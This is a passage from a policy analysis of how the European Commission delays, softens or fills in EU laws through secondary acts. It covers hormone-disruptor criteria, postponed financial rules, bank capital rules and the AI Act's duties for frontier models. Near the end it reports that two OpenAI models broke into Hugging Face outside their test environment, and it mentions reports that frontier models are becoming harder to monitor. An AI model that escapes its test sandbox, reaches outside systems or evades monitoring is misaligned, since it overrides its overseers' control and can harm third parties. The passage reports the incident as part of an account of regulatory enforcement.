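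The Commission sometimes uses this discretion to strengthen protection. epicenter.works credited the Commission with adopting two of the group's suggestions for the wallet that were missing from the technical framework behind the drafts. One prevents anyone from tracing a pseudonym back to the user's legal identity, and the other gives users a complete record of their transactions.

Sports pitches are a clearer example of tightening. Clubs spread rubber or plastic granules on artificial turf, and rain and players' shoes carry them into the surroundings. The agency's committees considered whether the EU should let clubs keep buying granules indefinitely if they installed barriers and other equipment to limit the losses, or ban the sale of granules. The risk committee preferred the ban, and the economic committee did not choose between the two.

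The Commission chose the ban, against the interests of owners who would have to replace their pitches, but allowed eight years instead of six. Clubs can therefore buy plastic granules until October 2031. After that, nobody may sell the granules to them, even if they have already paid for the barriers that the milder option would have required.

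## Delegated and implementing acts that come late or never

The Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act that they find too weak, but they have nothing to veto if the Commission never adopts one. An agreed duty that depends on such an act can then have no effect for years without anyone voting to weaken it. In 2009 EU legislators decided to keep hormone-disrupting substances out of pesticides, and they set a deadline of December 2013 for draft criteria to identify them. The criteria began to apply in November 2018.

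### Duties with and without a secondary rule

How much a missing rule matters depends on the wording of the law, and some duties are complete enough to bind companies without it. An EU regulation on ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, requires some financial firms to disclose information about ratings and leaves the details to the Commission. The Commission has postponed the details, but the duty remains. Linklaters' *European Commission delays Level 2 acts in sustainable finance legislation* warns that firms will have to decide for themselves how to comply and may reach different answers.

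Other duties cannot work without further rules. EU law requires some non-EU companies to start reporting on sustainability in 2029, using standards that the Commission is supposed to write. The pesticide ban had the same weakness, because regulators needed a definition of hormone disruptors to refuse them. The legislators therefore wrote a provisional test into the law.

Laws also differ in how firmly they oblige the Commission to act. According to A&O Shearman's *EC letter to AMLA & ESAs* (2025), the Commission sorts its powers to adopt rules under financial law into those it must use by a set date, those it must use but with no set date, and those it may choose whether to use. A set date makes it much easier to prove that the Commission is late.

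### The criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals

Endocrine disruptors interfere with hormones and can damage health. The pesticides regulation of 2009 bars active substances whose endocrine-disrupting properties may harm people or species other than the pest, unless exposure is negligible. A 2012 regulation similarly restricts biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents. It required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors by 13 December 2013. The pesticides regulation required only that the Commission submit draft criteria to the member states' committee by 14 December.

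The biocides and pesticides laws both had provisional criteria based on existing hazard classes. As Roger (2016) explains in *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars*, the biocides law required regulators to treat a substance as an endocrine disruptor if it was suspected of both causing cancer and harming reproduction. It also allowed them to do so if the substance was suspected of harming reproduction and had toxic effects on hormone-producing organs. The compulsory test did not include effects on hormones, so it could cover substances that do not disrupt them and miss some that do. The pesticides law had no provisional criteria for harm to wildlife.

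The Commission's environment department led the work, and the Commission had published draft criteria by 2013. That July it decided to carry out an impact assessment, a study of the economic and other effects of different options. *A Toxic Affair*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the journalist Stéphane Horel, described how chemical and pesticide trade associations, with BASF and Bayer at the forefront, had mobilised against the criteria and found allies inside the Commission. CHEManager's *EU Denies Holding Back on EDCs Under Pressure* (2015) reports that the investigation cited company emails urging an economic impact assessment. Food Packaging Forum's *EU policy on EDCs deliberately obstructed* puts the resulting delay at four years.

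The Commission denied that it had given in to pressure. The emails show that it did what the companies asked, but editors of toxicology journals also attacked the scientific basis of its recommendations in 2013, and other researchers published replies. So it is hard to say how much of the delay the lobbying caused.

Sweden complained about the missing act in October 2013. According to *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by the Council of the European Union's lawyers, the Commission replied only in February 2014 that it planned an impact assessment and a public consultation. Sweden then made a formal request, and the Commission answered in May that the work was still going on. Sweden sued on 4 July 2014. The Parliament, the Council, France, Denmark, the Netherlands and Finland joined the case on Sweden's side.

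The General Court ruled for Sweden on 16 December 2015, two years after the deadline for adopting the scientific criteria. In its press release, *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria* (2015), the General Court of the European Union explained that the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to adopt the criteria on time, despite criticism of its draft. The law did not require an impact assessment, and even a compulsory one would not have changed the deadline. The legislators had already weighed the internal market against health and the environment, and the Commission could not reopen that choice.

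The judgment only declared that the Commission had broken the law and left it to correct the breach. The Parliament urged the Commission to act in a resolution on 8 June 2016, and a week later the Commission presented two drafts, one for each law. Roger, writing that year, thought the criteria showed that the Commission had not learned from the judgment. In her reading, strong private opposition does not justify tampering with the level of protection set by the legislators.

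By the time governments voted on the pesticide draft in July 2017, it exempted substances designed to attack a pest's hormones. Regulators would have ignored such a substance's effects on other organisms in the pest's phylum, one of the broadest groups in biological classification. Insects, spiders and crustaceans share a phylum, so harm to bees or shrimps would not have counted against such an insecticide. Scholz (2017) reports that the Commission considered the exemption essential to winning a qualified majority of member states. Even with it, three governments voted against the draft and four abstained.

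In their European Parliament *Motion for a resolution on the draft Commission regulation amending Annex II* (2017), Jytte Guteland and Bas Eickhout argued that the exemption stopped part of the 2009 law from applying, which only a new law could do. They quoted the Commission's June 2016 statement that its task was to define endocrine disruptors, "not to decide how to regulate these substances". The Council had decided not to oppose the draft. Parliament blocked it on 4 October 2017 with 389 votes, above the 376 needed, to 235 against and 70 abstentions, according to its *Identifying endocrine disruptors*.

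The veto delayed the act by another six months but led to a stricter text. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/605* (2018), adopted on 19 April, dropped the exemption. Under the regulation, a substance is a disruptor if it alters the function of the hormone system and thereby causes an adverse effect. *Corrigendum to Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/605* (2018) then moved the start date from 20 October to 10 November 2018.

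The exemption survived in the biocide criteria, which the Commission adopted in September 2017 and which applied from 7 June 2018. In the preamble to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/2100* (2017), the Commission argued that substances aimed at the hormones of insects and similar pests do not generally endanger humans or other vertebrates, and that regulators must still assess their risks to other species. The Parliament could have objected to this act too, but the act took effect. Harm to bees can therefore help classify a substance as an endocrine disruptor when a farmer sprays it, but not always when the same substance is in a household insecticide.

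Regulators kept disagreeing about how to use the criteria. The Dutch authority, Ctgb, approved a fungicide in 2019 without assessing it against them, and an environmental group went to court. Ctgb's *European Court of Justice ruling clarifies European frameworks for plant protection products* (2024) reports the Court's April 2024 ruling, which came more than ten years after the original deadline. The ruling requires national authorities to consider possible endocrine-disrupting properties when they assess each product, and to use current science.

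### The 115 postponed financial rules

The Commission missed the deadline for the hormone criteria without asking the legislators to move it. In October 2025, by contrast, it openly postponed a set of financial rules. According to the European Commission's *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025), the financial laws of the previous legislative term gave it about 430 powers to adopt secondary rules. It classed 115 as non-essential and told the EU's financial supervisors that it would not use them before 1 October 2027. "Non-essential" here means that the law can work without the rule, which is a different test from the treaty's limit on delegation.

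The Commission said it was de-prioritising level 2 acts in financial services because a large number of rules makes compliance costly and complicated for firms, and because the Parliament and the Council need considerable resources to scrutinise them. The de-prioritised acts cover banking, insurance, securities markets, money laundering and, above all, sustainability reporting. CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2* and Linklaters describe what happens to some of the laws in the meantime.

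| Postponed rule | What the law provides | Position without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Details of ESG rating disclosures | Some financial firms must publish information about ratings | The duty applies, but firms may duplicate or contradict other disclosures |
| Requirements for open-ended funds that make loans | Such funds are normally closed-ended, so investors cannot withdraw on demand | Managers who want an open-ended fund lack clear conditions, and national regulators may differ |
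| Decisions on foreign sustainability standards | Non-EU issuers can skip EU reports if their own standards are equivalent | Issuers will probably have to wait to use the exemption |
| Reporting standards for non-EU companies | Reporting starts in 2029 | Companies cannot yet prepare for a known standard |

The second and third rows show that postponement can hurt the businesses it is meant to relieve, because a missing rule also blocks permissions and exemptions.

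The Commission's letter could not change the dates in the laws, so the Commission promised that when those laws next came up for revision, it would propose amending or repealing the powers that had deadlines. Revision takes time, and some of the rules due under those powers may never appear. Linklaters pointed out that the standards for non-EU companies were due by 30 June 2026, and that the Commission's pending proposal to amend the reporting law left that date in place. A missed deadline would put the Commission in the same legal position as in December 2013. But neither the Parliament nor the Council was likely to sue, because the Commission had consulted both before writing the letter.

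### The bank trading-risk rules

In banking, the Commission used delegated acts to postpone a law that was already complete. Banks must hold enough capital to absorb losses when the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade fall in value. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, rewrote the method for calculating that capital, finishing in January 2019. The EU made the new method binding in a 2024 regulation, with a start date of 1 January 2025.

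The same regulation let the Commission postpone the new method by up to two years, and soften it for up to three, if other countries' delays or deviations put EU banks at a disadvantage. The Commission first used this power on 24 July 2024, the same month the regulation entered into force, to move the start to 1 January 2026. On 12 June 2025 it moved the start again, to 1 January 2027. European Commission (2025) cited further delays in some major economies and the need to keep EU banks competitive. Canada and Japan had applied the standards by 2024, but the United States had not decided when or how it would.

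The two years were now used up, so the Commission turned to its power to soften the rules. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted on 4 June 2026, lets the new method start in January 2027 with reliefs until the end of 2029. The most important relief is a multiplier that a bank can use to offset any increase in its capital requirement. The bank recalculates the multiplier every three months by comparison with its current method. A test of whether a bank's internal model matches its actual profits and losses would be used only for monitoring.

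The Parliament and the Council had three months to object to the European Commission's act temporarily adjusting the Basel III market risk rules, with a possible extension of three more (European Commission, *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*). They were still examining it in August, according to a European Banking Authority note (EBA, 2026). If the act takes effect, the new method will formally apply, but banks that would have had to hold more capital under it can avoid the increase until five years after the original date.

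The legislators had agreed to this flexibility, so the Commission weakened only what the deal had allowed it to weaken. The two-year limit ruled out a third postponement, but it did less to protect the higher capital requirement, because the power to soften the rules had its own, longer limit.

### Privacy icons

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to tell people how they will use their personal data, which they usually do in a long notice that few people read. Article 12 lets organisations add standardised icons that give a quick overview, and empowers the Commission to decide by delegated act what information the icons should show. By May 2025, seven years after the regulation began to apply, the Commission had adopted no such act. In 2014 the Parliament had voted for a stronger version, in which a compulsory table of symbols was part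 of the law itself.

The article gives the Commission an option but sets no date, so the Commission broke no deadline. Companies can still draw their own symbols, but these help readers little unless every company uses the same ones. The Parliament's compulsory icons became voluntary in the negotiations and were then left without an official design.

### Remedies for a missing rule

Sweden used the only remedy that leads to a court ruling, an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The applicant must first call on the Commission to act and wait two months for it to define its position. If the Commission does not do so, the applicant has two more months to sue. Member states and EU institutions can bring a case over any act the Commission had a duty to adopt. A company or a campaign group can sue only over an act that the Commission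 should have addressed to it, which normally rules out general criteria or technical standards.

| Remedy | Who can use it | Result in the hormone case | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action for failure to act | Member states and EU institutions, with narrow access for others | A declaration that the Commission had broken the law | 26 months from Sweden's first complaint to the judgment, and 30 more until the biocide criteria applied |
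| Parliamentary pressure | The Parliament, through resolutions, questions and vetoes | A draft after the 2016 resolution, and a stricter text after the 2017 veto | One week after the resolution, and six months after the veto |
| Fallback in the law | The legislators, when they write the law | Provisional criteria for harm to people | No waiting time, but the criteria stayed for almost five years |

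Twenty-six months was fast for this kind of case. The court gave it priority and ruled one month after the hearing, and the law left almost no room for argument about the date. The General Court described such actions as "comparatively rare" in its press release. Few governments have a motive to bring a case like Sweden's, since many may welcome a delay.

The one-week interval in the table makes a resolution look more powerful than it is. The judgment was six months old by then, and the Commission must already have been close to finishing its drafts. A veto has more force, but members can use it only once there is a draft. Before that, they can mainly ask questions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s Environment Committee asks Jessika Roswall* reports that in June 2025 the committee's chair, Antonio Decaro, asked the environment commissioner to share the method for choosing which delegated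 and implementing acts would take priority in the name of simplification.

A fallback applies without a lawsuit, so it is the most useful protection for a duty that depends on further rules. Companies have a reason to press for the permanent test if the provisional one is strict, and to wait if it is lenient. The hormone fallback was too crude to create either incentive reliably. Legislators who left out a fallback can still postpone the duty, as they did for high-risk AI systems when technical standards ran late, but that gives the duty's opponents the time they wanted.

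### The Commission's case for delay

After losing to Sweden, the Commission defended its slowness. Food Packaging Forum's *EDCs* reports that the Commission's representative called the criteria pioneering work at the global level and said they needed "solid scientific grounds". A bad definition could have banned useful products or cleared harmful ones. The pesticide industry's association argued in 2017 that even the criteria with the exemption were unworkable and would hurt European farming.

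This defence would justify more time for research, but it does not explain the economic study. The legislators had already decided what should happen to endocrine disruptors, and the General Court held that their definition could rest only on scientific data. The Commission could also have asked the legislators for a later deadline, but it never did.

Food Packaging Forum's *EU Parliament vetoes EDC criteria* quotes the health commissioner, Vytenis Andriukaitis, as saying after Parliament's 2017 veto that "no deal is a bad deal for EU citizens", because the Commission's criteria for endocrine disruptors would have protected people better than the provisional ones. He was right that the veto kept the provisional criteria in force for longer, but the Commission produced a version without the exemption within months, and member states accepted it.

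The case for delay is stronger in finance, especially where a law is about to change. Ten of the 115 postponed acts would have revised the disclosure rules for sustainable investment, and the Commission was planning a major review of the regulation behind them. Firms could have paid to adapt their reports to the revised rules and then paid again after the review. The Commission had also proposed to abolish the sector-specific reporting standards on its list, so work on them would probably have been wasted.

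That reasoning does not apply to duties that stay in force. A firm that must publish ESG rating information now has to pay its own lawyers to work out requirements that one official text would have clarified for the whole market. Leaving the rule unwritten mostly saves work for the officials who would have written it and the legislators who would have checked it.

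## Codes of practice, guidelines and standards for frontier AI models

The AI Act's duties for the most capable models can bind companies without any further rule, unlike the ban on hormone-disrupting pesticides. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules did not change them. But the Act states them in only a few lines, and most of their practical content comes from a voluntary code of practice. More may later come from technical standards, which the Commission has not yet requested.

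### What Article 55 requires

The duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier AI. A systemic risk stems from these models' "high-impact capabilities" and can spread widely through the products built on them. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

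The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, publishes the wording of the four duties on its *Article 55* page. Each duty leaves an important question open.

| Duty | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour | Which tests to run, how often, and whether outsiders must run them |
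| Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model | How much risk may remain |
| Document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" | How many days a company may take |
| Ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | Which attackers the protection must withstand |

These duties are in addition to those of every provider of a general-purpose model. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the general duties as technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

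Article 55 counts as kept. Holistic AI, which sells compliance tools, reports in *Article 55* that the provision's wording has not changed since adoption. The main concession on timing was in the original law, which gives providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The computing threshold

Article 55 covers models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. In practice the presumption matters most, because a company can count operations before anyone agrees on how to measure capabilities.

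The Commission must update the threshold by delegated act when it no longer reflects the state of the art. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update but sets no deadline. A government that wanted a new threshold would therefore find it much harder to prove that the Commission was late than Sweden did over the hormone criteria.

The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, although the Commission had been considering a change for more than a year. In July 2025 Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the question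 separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the review among that year's priorities but, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), de-prioritised the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

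Article 51 names two technical trends that bear on the threshold of 10^25 operations. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, since more companies can pass it with models that are no longer near the frontier, but better algorithms let a company reach a given capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would lose the presumption, and its provider would have no Article 55 duties unless the model qualified on its capabilities or the Commission designated it. Regulation of such models would then depend more on the capability criteria, which the Commission has de-prioritised.

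The duties have so far stayed broad because the legislators wrote the threshold into the law itself and the Commission has not raised it. Opponents of the current scope need the Commission to do so. If it did, a veto would be difficult. A Council veto needs governments representing 65% of the EU's population, and Germany and France together have 33.65%. Without them, the other 25 governments would have only 1.35 percentage points to spare. The Parliament could still object by a majority of all its members.

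### Which models and providers count

The Act does not specify how much training makes a model "general-purpose", so the Commission addressed this in guidelines published in July 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The systemic-risk threshold is 100 times higher, and a provider whose model falls between the two normally has only the basic duties on documentation and copyright.

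Guidelines do not bind the courts, but companies have good reason to follow them because only the Commission enforces these rules. The Commission can also rewrite the guidelines without a committee vote or a period for objections, so the Parliament and the governments have less control over them than over a delegated act.

A company becomes subject to the duties when it places its model on the EU market. This clearly covers selling access to the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that it also covers building the model into the company's own product. The document mentions an exception for models used in purely internal processes, which does not extend to models with systemic risk.

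Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may still cover companies' strongest models when they are kept for internal use. However, the explanation about internal use relies on recital 97, which is not binding, while the Act's binding definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that used an unreleased model only to help its researchers could argue from the wording of this definition that the exclusion applies. The Commission could reply, based on the law's purpose, that the duty in Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale.

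### How the code gives the duties content

Holistic AI's *Article 56* reproduces the current text of the article, under which the AI Office must encourage codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code should identify the systemic risks and their sources and set out procedures for assessing and managing them, in proportion to their severity and probability. It should include measurable indicators "as appropriate". The AI Office may invite providers to help draw up a code, and civil society groups, academics and other companies may support the process. Providers can therefore help write the rules they must follow, which makes the drafting a veto point.

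Thirteen independent experts drew up the code for general-purpose models. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 (Jackson 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*), ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began to apply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter.

Its eighth commitment shows how the code adds detail. Article 55 requires a company to assess and mitigate risks, but does not say who inside the company is responsible for doing so. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the three measures that fill this gap:

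- Measure 8.1 requires a provider to define and allocate four responsibilities, namely risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must describe the allocation in its Safety and Security Framework, the document in which it explains how it manages systemic risk.
- Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.
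- Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture, so that these people take a reasoned and balanced approach.

A regulator can check the first two measures fairly easily by asking for an organisation chart and a budget, but the third would be much harder to prove or disprove.

Even this detail did not settle what companies must do. The Commission's report on how providers should interpret the eighth commitment appeared in October 2026, 15 months after the code. The report finds that Measure 8.1 most needs clarification and offers a detailed checklist for it. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and applies two principles of EU law that can conflict. Proportionality tends to lighten a company's duty, while *effet utile*, the principle that a rule must have practical effect, tends to strengthen it. Nobody votes on such a report, and it only makes recommendations,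 but a compliance officer may follow its checklist more closely than Article 55.

### Who signed and who refused

A provider that does not sign the code and has no harmonised standard to follow must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" with Article 55.

The Commission offered some benefits for signing the code of practice. Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) that companies that did not sign would not get the same legal certainty as signatories. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

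| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list of signatories | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI. The large American developers other than Meta and xAI have remained full signatories.

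Meta argued that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", but it must still comply with the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, objected to the transparency and copyright chapters as harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It refused these two chapters, which apply to every provider, and accepted the safety chapter, which was written for the most dangerous models. This suggests that some of the strongest industry resistance concerned training data and disclosure, not safety testing. The evidence is limited, however, because the safety chapter mostly spells out duties that xAI would have had anyway.

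IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, recommended the code by saying that AI stakeholders had helped to design it and that it was "aligned with their needs". This may have reassured companies, but a critic could take it as a sign that the rules were too lenient.

### The power to approve the code

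The 2026 amendment removed a power that could have given the code more weight. Under the original Article 56, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". It was unclear from the article what this would mean for a company that had refused to sign. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, replaced that paragraph with a requirement that the Commission assess whether a code covers the duties and publish the result. In its assessment, the Commission must take the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives.

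Article 55 still refers to providers that do not adhere to "an approved code of practice", although Article 56 no longer contains a procedure for approving one. A company might use this inconsistency to dispute the code's legal status, but the practical effect is probably small because the Commission already treats the code as an official way to show compliance.

The Commission still has a fallback, but it can hardly use it. It may set common rules through an implementing act if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. These rules could apply to Meta as well as to the signatories. But the Commission confirmed the code on 1 August 2025, so it would first have to declare that a code it had endorsed and asked companies to sign was inadequate.

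The amendment therefore removed one of the Commission's options but left every company's duty in place. For providers that do not join the code, the Commission has to argue case by case from the general wording of Article 55.

### Harmonised standards

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, and the Commission would have to rebut that presumption to find a breach. Signing the code gives a company weaker protection, because it provides evidence for the company's case but no presumption of compliance.

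| Instrument | Who writes it | Effect | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | Explain how the Commission reads the law | Published in July 2025 |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with companies and others taking part | Signatories can use it to show compliance | In use since August 2025 |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Companies that follow it are presumed to comply | Not yet requested for general-purpose models |
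| Common rules | The Commission, after a committee vote | Would bind every provider | Available only if the code proves inadequate |

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk AI systems, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it updated the request and moved the deadline to August. The first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development.

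The first standard came 41 months after the original request. If the standards bodies worked at the same speed on general-purpose models, a request made at the end of 2026 would produce a first standard in spring 2030. Models and testing methods will have changed a lot by then.

The lack of standards has done less damage to the duties on frontier models than to the high-risk rules. The amending legislators gave it as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Opponents of the frontier duties could not use the same argument, because the Act provided for a code of practice as a substitute and the code was ready just in time. The comparison is limited, because the high-risk rules cover many more companies and require supervisors in every member state, who were also not in place on time.

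The lack of a presumption of conformity may even help the regulator. The Commission can accept the code as evidence, test the model and still conclude that the provider has done too little. That conclusion would be much harder to reach under a standard that contained only lenient tests. But companies that sign get less certainty for their effort, and a company that refuses, such as Meta, gives up less.

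Article 55 lets providers rely on codes only "until a harmonised standard is published". By then, the standards committee will have rewritten much of what the code now settles. Anyone who lost an argument over the code's drafting would get another chance in the committee, probably with less public attention.

### The rules of procedure

The Commission did adopt one implementing act on time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, dated 20 July 2026, sets out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. The act was first on the Commission's list of priorities in February. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

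Under the regulation, the Commission can ask a provider to give evaluators the model's source code, its weights (the numbers learned in training), access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider cannot tell which behaviour they are testing. Providers may not impose technical limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

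The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with any provider, and whether they had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. A provider may object in writing to an expert. These checks should reduce conflicts of interest, but they may also shrink the pool of experts, since people who know how to test frontier models have often worked with the companies that build them.

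Companies received procedural protection in return. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file. The regulation also sets time limits for imposing and collecting fines.

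In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The measures may include keeping a model off the market, and they require only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law.

This provision could be open to challenge. Wilson Sonsini and the Commission both describe the Act as allowing the Commission to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The powers behind the implementing regulation concern the arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. A provider could argue that an order to stop a release is a new power that only the legislators could grant, as the Court of Justice held when the Council gave border guards the power to board ships. The Commission could answer that, for proceedings to be effective, it needs a way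 to prevent damage while they are under way. Until a court decides, the Commission risks losing a case if it uses the provision, but a provider that ignores an order also takes a serious risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information and documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

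The AI Office had spent the previous year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, which remain its preferred tool. In an answer published before the change, the European Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" and that it would use its formal powers where the dialogues were not sufficient.

On 24 August the AI Office sent providers of general-purpose AI models its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. He wrote that it now seemed to expect companies to have already checked whether their models counted as general-purpose or systemic, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or complied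 with its chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports from a Commission briefing on 1 September that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and were aimed particularly at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary dialogues or had not published a summary of their training data.

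The safety questions had become more urgent after an incident in July. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside their test environment. Gao (2026) reported in *EU AI regulation enters the "substantive enforcement" phase*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, the Parliament's former co-rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents without undue delay had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. If Benifei was right, at least one of the four duties had little effect while companies knew they would not be penalised for a breach.

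The Commission's public tone then hardened. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The same month, three civil society organisations and several researchers wrote to EU leaders asking for the information requests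 to be followed by evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Their letter suggests that the Commission had not yet gone beyond asking questions.

The letter's main criticism was that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. A provider reports how much computing it used, chooses and runs many of its own tests, and decides which incidents are serious enough to report. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims. The new procedural rules make these checks legally possible, but someone still has to carry them out.

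Staff numbers limit how far the AI Office can enforce Article 55. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed adding 38 enforcement staff. A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

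The 2026 amendment added a sentence to the Act requiring that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" to enforce the law. The sentence gives no figure and applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Parliament and the Council decide each year how many people the Office can hire. The proposal for 38 more employees depends on the 2027 budget. A government that wants lighter supervision of frontier models could press for a smaller budget without reopening the AI Act.

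## Amending a law before it applies

The Parliament and the Council can also amend the AI Act itself, and they have done so once. Nine days before most of the Act was due to apply, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, narrows several duties and adds two bans.

### Why long transition periods invite changes

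The treaties give a published law no special protection before it applies, so the legislators can amend it at any time by the usual procedure. During the transition period, the people a rule is meant to protect have not yet had the protection, so few of them notice a postponement. Most companies have not yet paid the full cost of complying, so a delay saves them money. Companies that prepared early lose, because they have already paid costs that their competitors avoid.

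Long transitions also run past elections. The Parliament that adopted the AI Act in March 2024 held its last session a month later, and a new Parliament and a new Commission took over the preparations.

The new Commission made reopening existing laws part of its programme. According to the Council's press release of 29 June 2026, the Commission had put forward ten "omnibus" packages since February 2025, on subjects including sustainability, chemical products, the environment, cars and food safety. The due diligence directive was among the first laws affected, and legislators cut it again before any company had to comply. A law in one of these areas was therefore more likely to be reopened after 2025, even if nothing had gone wrong with it.

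### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, 15 months after the AI Act entered into force. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* describes the proposal as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce the regulatory burden.

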